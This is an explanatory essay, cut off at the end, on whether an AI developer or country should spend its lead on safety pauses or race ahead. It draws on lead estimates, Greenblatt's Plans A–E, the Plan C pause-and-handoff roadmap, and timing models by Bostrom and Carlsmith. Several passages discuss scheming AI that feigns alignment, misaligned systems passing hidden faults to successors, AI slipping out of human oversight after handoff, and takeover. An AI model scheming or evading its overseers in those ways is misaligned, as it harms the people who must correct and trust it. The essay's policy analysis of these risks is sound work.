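# Spending an AI Lead on Safety or Using It to Stay Ahead

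## What a lead in AI is and what it can be used for

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time the nearest rival would need to match the leader's current capabilities. Analysts usually measure it in months, between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind or between countries, chiefly the United States and China. The leader can slow down to study the systems it has already built and release them carefully, accepting a smaller lead. Writers on AI policy call this spending, or burning, the lead. Alternatively, it can press ahead, using the lead to advance as fast as possible and make its advantage last.

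Companies began to face this choice in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the companies with the most capable models should slow their progress so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

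### Months, points and chips

Most published estimates of the US–China lead are based on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model. To measure the lead in months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day, finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, and counts the time since then. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The widest gap in the series is the 14 months between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

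The method has two weaknesses. First, companies release models every few weeks or months, so progress on the index comes in steps and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can match the lagging model to the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth lines through both series, and each choice gives a different number of months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the smooth lines. Second, Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, therefore adds two months to the American lead, though that figure is the writer's personal estimate.

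A capability gap, by contrast, is how much better the leader's model is at one moment. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Even if that is true, Chinese models could still be half a year behind, because the percentage depends on how a test awards points and doesn't measure how long the laggard needs to close the gap.

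A resource gap, by contrast, is the leader's advantage in computing power ("compute"), staff, money or data. American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. The think tank IFP, whose work ChinaTalk relies on, estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is one form of fast-following, or drafting, in which a laggard makes progress by learning from the leader's released models, methods and data.

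China leads in some resources that do little to improve its models. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips Chinese developers lack. She thinks much of the American fear of falling behind comes from confusing inputs like electricity with frontier capability.

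### The same six months at two speeds

The distinction between months and capability matters most when progress speeds up. Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months behind. The lead is then six months on every date, whatever happens to the speed of progress. The capability gap is however many points the leader gained in its latest six months:

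| Speed of progress | Gap after a six-month lead | Comparable step between past models |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since September 2024 | 7 points | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| 1.9 times the trend | 13 points | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 |
| 10 times the trend | 70 points | Nearly three times the step from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 |

The middle row uses a real measurement from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own version of the index, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The 1.9 figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending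 on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

The bottom row is hypothetical and corresponds to five years of progress in six months. Nobody knows whether the index would still be meaningful at that level. But people have this kind of speed in mind when they talk about a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, probably because AI systems do much of the AI research. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months. In such a period, a laggard six months behind could face a far more capable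 system than its own, even though it would have an equivalent half a year later.

### Who is ahead of whom

People often speak of "the lead" when they mean one of three different things.

The lead one American company has over another is rarely more than a few months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held the top place for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held it for about a year. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest stay since, at just over three months. Time at the top is only a rough guide to lead time, because a company can displace its own model and a rival can come very close without passing.

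One country can also be ahead of another. By release date, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Recent estimates are close to that average. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the gap at six and a half months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that it may grow to nine as export controls and measures against distillation take effect. The estimate also depends on which models are compared. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. The same comparison gives an average gap of 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at the long-run trend,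 so part of the disagreement over the gap in months comes from how it is measured.

A careful developer's lead over a careless one is the hardest kind to establish, and no index measures it, but much of the case for staying ahead depends on it. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, gives the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of them believes that humanity faces a 50% chance of extinction if it gets there first and a 60% chance if its competitor does. If the competitor is certain to rush, that country has a strong reason to rush as well. If the two percentages were swapped, the safety argument for winning would disappear, leaving only the wish to win. The safety argument therefore depends on how each country compares itself with its competitor, and neither is a neutral judge.

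Confusing a company's lead with its country's lead produces bad plans. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic alone stops for four months, OpenAI takes the lead, and the American lead over China shrinks from seven months to OpenAI's five. A longer halt by Anthropic would not shrink it further, as long as OpenAI keeps up its pace. Only the American companies together can spend the seven months, through an agreement or because a law requires it, and even then Amodei regards the lead over China as the limit on how far they can slow down. A seven-month national lead also doesn't show that the leading company is more careful than the ones behind it.

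### From stopping to speeding up

A developer with a lead has more options than slowing down or racing. The most drastic is to stop developing more capable models. Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead, where a developer slows but does not fall behind, from dropping out of the race, where it stops or slows even though others will pass it. A developer might drop out because it refuses to cause a catastrophe, even one that someone else may cause anyway. It could still do safety research for everyone's benefit. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

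Pacing, the milder form, slows capability progress without halting it so that safety work can keep up. A government or an industry agreement can pace development by limiting the compute that goes into new models, or by limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. One version is a fixed waiting period during which developers may not use a new frontier model to build more capable ones.

A developer can also keep training new models but test them in-house for longer before release. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. Delaying releases might even lengthen the true lead, because rivals would have fewer new models to learn from. For that reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want estimates of how the gap would change during a slowdown, which the current gap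 does not show.

A developer can also use its lead by moving staff and compute from capability work to safety work, which is less visible from outside. Much of this safety work is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The move slows capability progress by as much as those people and chips would have contributed, but it may speed up safety work by more if safety teams were short of both.

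Each of these measures takes extra time or compute, or lowers the AI system's performance. Writers on AI safety call this the safety tax. If careful testing adds three months to a project, a developer with a six-month lead uses up half of it, and a developer with a seven-week lead falls behind.

A leader can also carry on unchanged, which is what happens if nobody decides anything. It then keeps its lead only as long as its rivals do not move faster.

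At the far end of the range, a leader speeds up. It buys more compute, has AI systems do more of its research and guards its methods more closely, while its government tightens export controls on chips. The most ambitious aim is a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to prevail over all rivals combined. Some people favor speeding up now so that they can slow down later with a more comfortable lead. Qian asked people in Washington who held this view how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

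A company can combine these options. It may shift researchers to alignment and delay a release while still training its next model at full speed. Whether it has "slowed down" depends on which activity one looks at.

### Why takeoff makes the choice harder

Extra time helps safety researchers more when the models they can study are closer to the dangerous ones. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks researchers can now learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong in training, and estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

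A takeoff would also add labour. If AI systems can do most of the alignment research, far more of it will get done in a month than when a few hundred people did everything. How much more is uncertain. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before, so a month of AI-assisted safety research probably wouldn't produce a year's worth of results.

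Faster progress also means that a leader gives up more capability for each month it pauses. At the ordinary trend, a one-month pause forgoes a little over one point on Epoch's index. At ten times that trend, it forgoes almost 12 points, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A three-month pause uses up half of a six-month lead at either speed, but it forgoes 35 points in the fast case, compared with 3 or 4 at the ordinary trend. In the fast case, the leader may still be 35 points ahead after the pause, provided its rival progresses no faster than the leader did over the same range.

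The handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work, probably falls in this period too. If those systems have hidden alignment faults, they may pass them on to their successors, with fewer people in a position to notice. A developer would therefore want to examine the systems for as long as it could before trusting them. If it acts alone and wants to avoid falling behind, it has only as much time as its lead provides, and Carlsmith warns that this may not be much if everyone has been racing.

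## Spending a lead on safety: when to pause and for how long

A developer that decides to spend its lead on safety still has to choose when to slow down and how much of the lead to use. A plan that suits a ten-year lead would make little sense for a three-month lead. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt therefore sorts strategies by how much political will exists to act on AI risk and how much lead time it could secure. The risk he considers is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize power from people.

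| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AI systems with limited compute, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |

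Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the most useful remaining work is building political will. He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He argues that safety efforts should concentrate on Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

The amount of time available largely determines whether humans or AI systems do the safety research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version of Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of its writers commented that the delay gives many people years of access to AI systems of roughly human ability. Plan C allows only a few months, in which human researchers would achieve little, so AI systems have to do most of the work. Under Plan D, the safety team has no control over the pace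 of development.

### The Plan C roadmap

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, set out Plan C in an alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. They call it a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary by another writer, presents it in a clearer order. The roadmap is for a responsible company whose rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. Its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of AI takeover, but they lean towards proceeding and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their odds of winning.

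American companies lead Chinese ones by about seven months, which is in the middle of that range. A single company's lead is usually near the bottom. Greenblatt and Larsen think the roadmap would also suit a US government that regulated its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

The company begins with a preparation phase, which lasts until AI triples the pace of its research labour or can do virtually all of the job of a fairly senior research engineer as it was in early 2025. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that until then AI systems are too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research. It is hard to tell whether that point has already passed. The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic employees informally reported to METR would put their company well beyond it. The twofold speed-up in the progress of its models doesn't settle the question,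 because making staff faster without adding chips doesn't speed up progress proportionally.

The company then keeps making its models more capable while it puts them to work on safety. By now the models are capable enough that scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals, becomes a serious concern. The company uses some of the AI labour to gain time, perhaps by demonstrating risks to governments or developing technology to verify an international agreement. Either could turn Plan C into Plan B or Plan A.

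The pause starts when the company has what Greenblatt and Larsen call a minimum-handoff AI, a system with enough general ability to take over AI research and ongoing safety work once the company has aligned it and improved some of its narrower skills. The definition covers only ability, so a model can meet it while still scheming. During the pause, the company stops raising general capability and tries to make its existing systems trustworthy and good at safety work.

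The pause ends with the handoff. From then on, AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, manage outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend handing off once AI systems can do all of this, because the systems would do it much faster than people.

They write that the plan's most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI, since a few months are not enough to ensure a high degree of safety. They also expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

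### Why part of the lead has to be left over

If the company paused until a rival caught up, its AI systems would take charge in the middle of a close race. They would have to either stay ahead while making sure that each generation built an aligned successor, or find a way to stall competitors, such as a deal or sabotage, and both options take time.

How much time the leader needs depends on the safety tax, the extra time and resources it takes to build AI safely. If the tax is small, the leader can share its safety methods with everyone, and competitors will use them. If it is large, competitors who are racing hard will ignore the methods. The leader then has to stay ahead while doing extra safety work that its rivals skip, persuade governments to restrain those rivals, or sabotage the rivals itself.

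Suppose that safe development takes one and a half times as long as careless development. A company that hands off with a two-month lead would make four months' worth of progress in the next six months while its careless rival made six, so the two would then be level. If the company had used up its lead before the handoff, it would fall behind immediately.

The length of the pause therefore depends on the benefit and risk of each additional month. Another month gives the company a better chance of removing scheming and making the handoff work, but makes it more likely that a rival overtakes it. Greenblatt and Larsen would pause for longer if they found signs of scheming or if the safety work went slowly, and for less time if competitors were close. By default, they expect the pause to use up most of the lead.

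### The argument for pausing late

The company could also spend the same months earlier, while its models are weaker. In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the writer finds the case for waiting "pretty fuzzy" and reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. By default, the company should hand off to AI systems at the minimum-handoff level, after making them aligned and competent at safety work.
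2. The later it slows down, the more its AI systems speed up safety research, so each month of the pause produces more.
3. Stronger models may also be more useful to study, because they are closer to the systems the company will have to trust.
4. The risk of catastrophe before the threshold is fairly low compared with the risk after it, given the precautions the company can take.

The argument depends on the premise about risk before the threshold, which the roadmap does not state. It also treats the lead as a fixed amount of time, so the company cannot use a month early and still have it at the threshold.

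Some rough numbers show how much the additional labour could matter. In one estimate, which the summary's writer attributes to Greenblatt with some hesitation, he assumes that safety research speeds up by the same factor as AI research, raised to the power of 0.6. Larsen's 80% range for the speed-up of AI research at the threshold is 5 to 100 times. Combining the two gives the amount of safety work in a three-month pause:

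| Speed-up of AI research | Speed-up of safety research | Safety work in a three-month pause, at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (end of preparation) | 1.9 times | 6 months |
| 5 times (low end at the threshold) | 2.6 times | 8 months |
| 15 times (AI codes better than people) | 5.1 times | 15 months |
| 100 times (high end at the threshold) | 16 times | 4 years |

The last row is probably too generous, because Greenblatt expects safety research to lag further behind once the speed-up exceeds 15. If Larsen's low end is right, the case for waiting is much weaker, because the company would take on the risk of building much more capable systems in exchange for about a third more safety work.

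People also have to check the AI systems' work. For this reason, Greenblatt and Larsen argue against scaling beyond the threshold. They think smarter systems would not get more research done, because the company would have to hold them back until people understood their work well enough to trust it. But checking could also become the bottleneck before the threshold. Pausing later would then produce little extra safety work, although the company could still learn something from studying stronger models.

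### What could go wrong before and after the pause

A company following the roadmap has to use systems that are almost capable of running AI research before it knows whether they are aligned. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that pushing to the threshold would probably carry a substantial risk of takeover if the company's controls on its models failed along the way. They still think that accepting some of this risk early probably minimises the total risk, because it leaves more time to make the handoff safe. This is a judgment, since nobody has measured the early risk or the risk from the handoff.

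The company could also miss the threshold. To recognise a minimum-handoff AI, it has to estimate what a model could do after further alignment work and training in narrower skills, and Larsen's range of 5 to 100 suggests how uncertain that estimate is. If AI progressed at ten times the recent trend, a company that realised a month late that it had crossed the threshold would have overshot it by almost 12 points on Epoch AI's index. Its leaders would also have a commercial reason to judge that each new model fell just short of the threshold.

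Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies will scale past the threshold too quickly and then formally keep people in charge for too long. In practice, the AI systems would take over anyway, because people would be too slow to follow what was happening, and nobody would have checked beforehand whether the systems were ready.

A late pause also requires the lead to last until then. If a rival closes the gap while the company is still scaling, the company will have no lead left to spend on safety when it reaches the threshold, whereas an earlier pause would at least have used it.

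Progress may also be unusually fast after a pause. Chips and ideas for better algorithms accumulate while developers hold back, and a developer that resumes can use them all at once. Writers on AI policy call this an overhang. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith mentions it as one way restraint could backfire. He also cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same chips would provide 1.4 times as much effective compute after a four-month pause and about 23 times as much after three years. The overhang is therefore a much bigger problem for Plans A and B than for Plan C, unless AI systems have already greatly sped up algorithmic progress.

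The same trend helps laggards catch up. Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause that covers most of the industry, since fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments. A company that pauses alone does not get that slowdown, because its rivals keep working at full speed.

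### When to pause earlier

Greenblatt and Larsen describe several situations in which the company might slow down before the threshold. It might no longer be sure it can control smarter models, which would be a natural place to stop. Or its lead might be so large that it could pause early and still have enough time left at the threshold, though they think this is unlikely under Plan C.

Poor security can also justify an early slowdown. If China's progress depends mostly on leaked American models and methods, American companies that slow down together also slow their rival and lose almost none of their lead. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the companies could then advance only as fast as China would on its own, either throughout or until the threshold, where they would spend their lead. The assumption that each month of early pausing uses up a month of lead is false in this case, and it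 is already partly false if distillation has shortened the American lead as much as IFP thinks.

Carlsmith gives a reason to pause earlier that has little to do with alignment. As AI gives more people the means to make biological weapons, the danger may grow faster than the world's defences improve. A pause that begins late would prolong that more dangerous period.

He also thinks that planning around a single pause can be misleading. He thinks developers should meet safety standards at each new level of capability before moving to the next, and regulators should adjust the standards if unapproved projects are catching up. The standards must be achievable, or developers could never proceed. This system would not depend on choosing the right threshold for one pause. But a company that could pause for only three months in total could not stop for long at every level, so the approach suits a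 group of companies or countries better than a lone leader.

In other cases, Greenblatt and Larsen would keep scaling past the threshold, such as when the company has a reliable way to prevent scheming in stronger models or needs them for something other than a handoff. One such use is whole brain emulation, which would run a copy of a human mind on a computer so that people could work at AI speed. The roadmap's guess, with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years even with an enormous effort, so it is almost hopeless under Plan C.

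### How long waiting pays

Unlike the roadmap, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calculates the best length of a pause. The calculation is for a world without rivals and counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching at once is then better than never launching as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

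The answer changes if safety work can reduce the danger first. Let P be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, which is 1/40 or 2.5%, and m1 the risk afterwards, which is 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. In the simplest version of the model, another year of waiting pays if

yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting a year. Some people would die during that year who would have lived much longer after a successful launch, although they would have faced a small risk of death in any case. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, this loss is 1.9 percentage points, so waiting the year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 18%.

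The best delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. Starting from a 20% risk, the rule gives a wait of about 15 months if each year of safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk, and about two and a half years if it removes half. If each year removes only 10%, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5% it is best not to wait. Bostrom finds the same pattern across his scenarios. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove and very slow progress makes waiting less useful. His recommended delays are usually a few years at most. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to human-level AI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

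This agrees with the roadmap about pausing late, but for a different reason. Bostrom wants to move quickly because people are dying in the meantime, while Greenblatt and Larsen want to save a scarce lead for when it will do the most good. His result also depends on whose interests count. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors, including what would be best for humanity's long-term survival. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

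Carlsmith does a similar calculation with different numbers. He puts the average yearly risk of death at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year of it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years. He also gives future generations much more weight than Bostrom's model does, so he thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years.

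Carlsmith argues that further delay can do more harm than good if the remaining risk is small and falling slowly. He therefore does not conclude that the world should wait until superintelligence is certainly safe, and he disagrees with people who want a pause to last until someone formally proves it safe.

Neither calculation includes a rival who continues while the leader waits. For a company under Plan C, the main downside of pausing another month is the added chance of being overtaken, multiplied by how much worse things would be if the rival got there first. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, a win for the less careful one adds 10 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If another month of pausing raised the chance of being overtaken by 20 percentage points, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 2 points to be worthwhile. Bostrom's rule requires about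 that much reduction from a whole year of pausing.

### How much each extra month lowers the risk

Nobody has measured how much each month of a pause reduces the risk. Greenblatt's risk estimates fall from 75% under Plan E to 7% under Plan A, a drop of 68 percentage points for about ten years of extra time, or nearly 0.6 points a month. But the plans also differ in how hard people try and how well they cooperate, so we can't conclude from this average that a four-month pause under Plan C would reduce the risk by about 2 points.

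The first months of a delay could be much more valuable than the average month. Carlsmith expects them to be the most valuable because researchers would do the easiest useful work first. But some problems may take a minimum amount of time, and a pause that ends before researchers solve them would achieve much less. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. He does not expect it to be solved in time.

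These views can be partly reconciled if AI systems do much of the work. Three months at the threshold could equal 15 months of ordinary research if AI research speeds up 15-fold, as in the table above. Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is and how much of the work consists of experiments or human checking that AI labour cannot speed up. The available figures are personal judgments by people who work on AI risk, and no developer has yet tested them with such a pause.

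### Letting rivals overtake

All of these plans are for a company that wants to stay ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider the possibility that it stops scaling and lets itself be overtaken, which they call self-immolation. The company would put all its resources into safety and preparing for the handoff, then give the results to whichever developer carries out the handoff. Because the company would be giving up so much, the decision would also be strong evidence to governments and competitors that it was seriously worried.

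The main objection is that the new leader may be in too much of a hurry to apply the methods it receives, or lack the skill to apply them well. Greenblatt and Larsen take this objection seriously, but warn that a company has an obvious interest in believing it. Carlsmith similarly argues that whoever remains in the race still poses the original danger. He still sees reasons to drop out, such as reducing the pressure on others to race, or acting as one would want every developer in the same position to act.

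Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a plan for an imaginary developer, Magma, whose only goal is to minimise extreme risks, so it would accept losing the race if that made the outcome safer. The leaders in the Plan C roadmap, by contrast, also want to win. Greenblatt and Larsen think self-immolation is unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company because chief executives will push to stay ahead, but they find it quite plausible that people would see it in hindsight as the obviously right choice.

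Being overtaken is also less dangerous if the rival would slow down too. Carlsmith argues that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 10% if neither country rushes and 50% if only one does, so winning might not be worth the added risk. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. A leader that assumes its rival will race may cause the race it fears. But a rival that does not believe the danger is real may rush whatever the leader does.

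## The case for pressing ahead instead

If a rival will rush whatever the leader does, slowing down may only change who builds the most dangerous systems first. People who favour pressing ahead start from this worry. Their argument has five premises:

1. Whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can secure a lasting advantage over everyone else.
2. A rival who got there first would be more careless, or would do more harm with the advantage.
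3. A lead shrinks if its holder does not use it.
4. The leader can do the safety work later, when it has better AI to help and no rival close behind.
5. Pressing ahead until then does not add too much risk.

If all five are true, the leader should use its lead to beat its rivals and turn to safety afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a milder version of this argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). His proposal is close to Plan C, because he would slow down while AI was speeding up its own development.

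### How being first could become permanent

The first premise relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain how advanced AI is supposed to provide it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Such systems could do most or all labour, and large numbers of them working together would speed up economic growth and research. This would in turn lead to military superiority.

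The case for pressing ahead depends largely on how much AI research speeds up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if this made AI development only ten times as fast, a lead of a few months would be worth years of progress at the old pace.

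*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the race to superintelligence, argues that such a lead would give a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. AI would have to advance military capability so far and so fast that rivals could not keep up or intervene in time, and it would have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. New inventions also have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. A leader with a seven-month lead would have to turn its better AI into working weapons or defences before its rival had equally good AI. The first premise is therefore most plausible if takeoff is very fast and the decisive tools are mostly software. A company would also need either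 its government's support or an advantage over that government.

Racing is much less urgent if AI does not give anyone a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the other countries could then resist the winner together and might catch up in time.

### Who would be safer in first place

Many advocates of racing fear what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence, but the people who control the winning system may be dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat other states would also give those people a decisive advantage over their own country. They might work for one company, lead a government project or belong to the security services. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy's survival would depend on their goodwill and competence.

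Developers could build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as we expect soldiers to do. Katzke and Futerman think this requires political oversight and research in ethics and political philosophy as well as computer science. A race leaves less time for that work and encourages secrecy. Comparing the two countries' present governments overstates the benefit of winning, because the race could change how the winning country is governed. An American winner could still be less dangerous than an authoritarian one.

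Racing can also make the more careful side take less care. If racing raised the safer country's risk in Carlsmith's example from 50% to 60%, the same as its competitor's, safety would no longer be a reason for that country to win.

The rival may become more careful in turn. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have a similar reason to share alignment methods, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing would help most if the safety tax were small.

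### What a shrinking lead justifies

Rivals usually catch up with a leader that stops advancing. This is a reason to use a lead before it disappears, but a developer can use it for safety work as well as for racing. The third premise is mainly an argument against continuing at the usual pace and saving the lead for a pause that may come too late.

Pressing ahead might not preserve the lead either. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals can steal the research and models of an American superintelligence project, they can keep pace with little effort, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack it. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Tighter security would also have drawbacks, since intense surveillance could deter talented researchers and gathering the work in a few places would make it easier to attack.

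### Putting off the safety work

The fourth premise, like the case for pausing late, starts from the idea that better AI should make safety research more productive. But this only supports building systems capable enough to help with that research, not building much more capable ones first.

To win a decisive advantage, a leader also has to rely on AI systems powerful enough to overwhelm other countries before it gets the promised time for safety work. If those systems are misaligned, it may never get that time.

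Hendrycks and colleagues think people would very likely lose control if they let AI systems run AI research on their own at full speed. Current safeguards are only partly reliable, and researchers cannot repeatedly test the later stages without risking disaster.

The premise could still hold if a leader won with AI that it already knew how to control, such as a very large number of systems no more capable than people. It could then take its time developing anything stronger. But nobody knows whether systems limited enough for people to supervise could be powerful enough to overcome a nuclear-armed rival.

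### Why the race may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic, and it would also be more likely, because only very rapid progress could put one country so far ahead, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. They also warn of a coup. Stronger evidence that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage is therefore also stronger evidence that racing is dangerous.

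A country could avoid the danger of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, or if it could hide its project. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely to work, because others could monitor energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. They also argue that a country whose rivals are unaware has no reason to race. That seems hasty, since a rival could recognize the stakes next year, and the leader might want to be far ahead by then. But a public national effort to win would probably alert the rival sooner. Rivals might also hold back from attacking because they expected to win themselves. In that case the race would be too close for the leader to have any lead to spend on safety.

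Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state might start with espionage, then secretly degrade the training of a rival's models. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, or bomb the data centres as a late resort.

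Moving data centres deep underground to protect them could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. This would add several years, while the American lead over China is about seven months, so a leader that waited for the bunkers would lose its lead long before they were ready.

Other writers doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless, though they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Carlsmith considers mutual sabotage dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to defend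 their projects.

A leader can't be sure whether rivals will stop it or leave it alone. The risk of attack would probably be highest when the leader was closest to winning.

### When racing is worth the risk

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government concerned only with its own survival would still race. In the example, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control. If it does not, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally disastrous. Racing therefore lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points.

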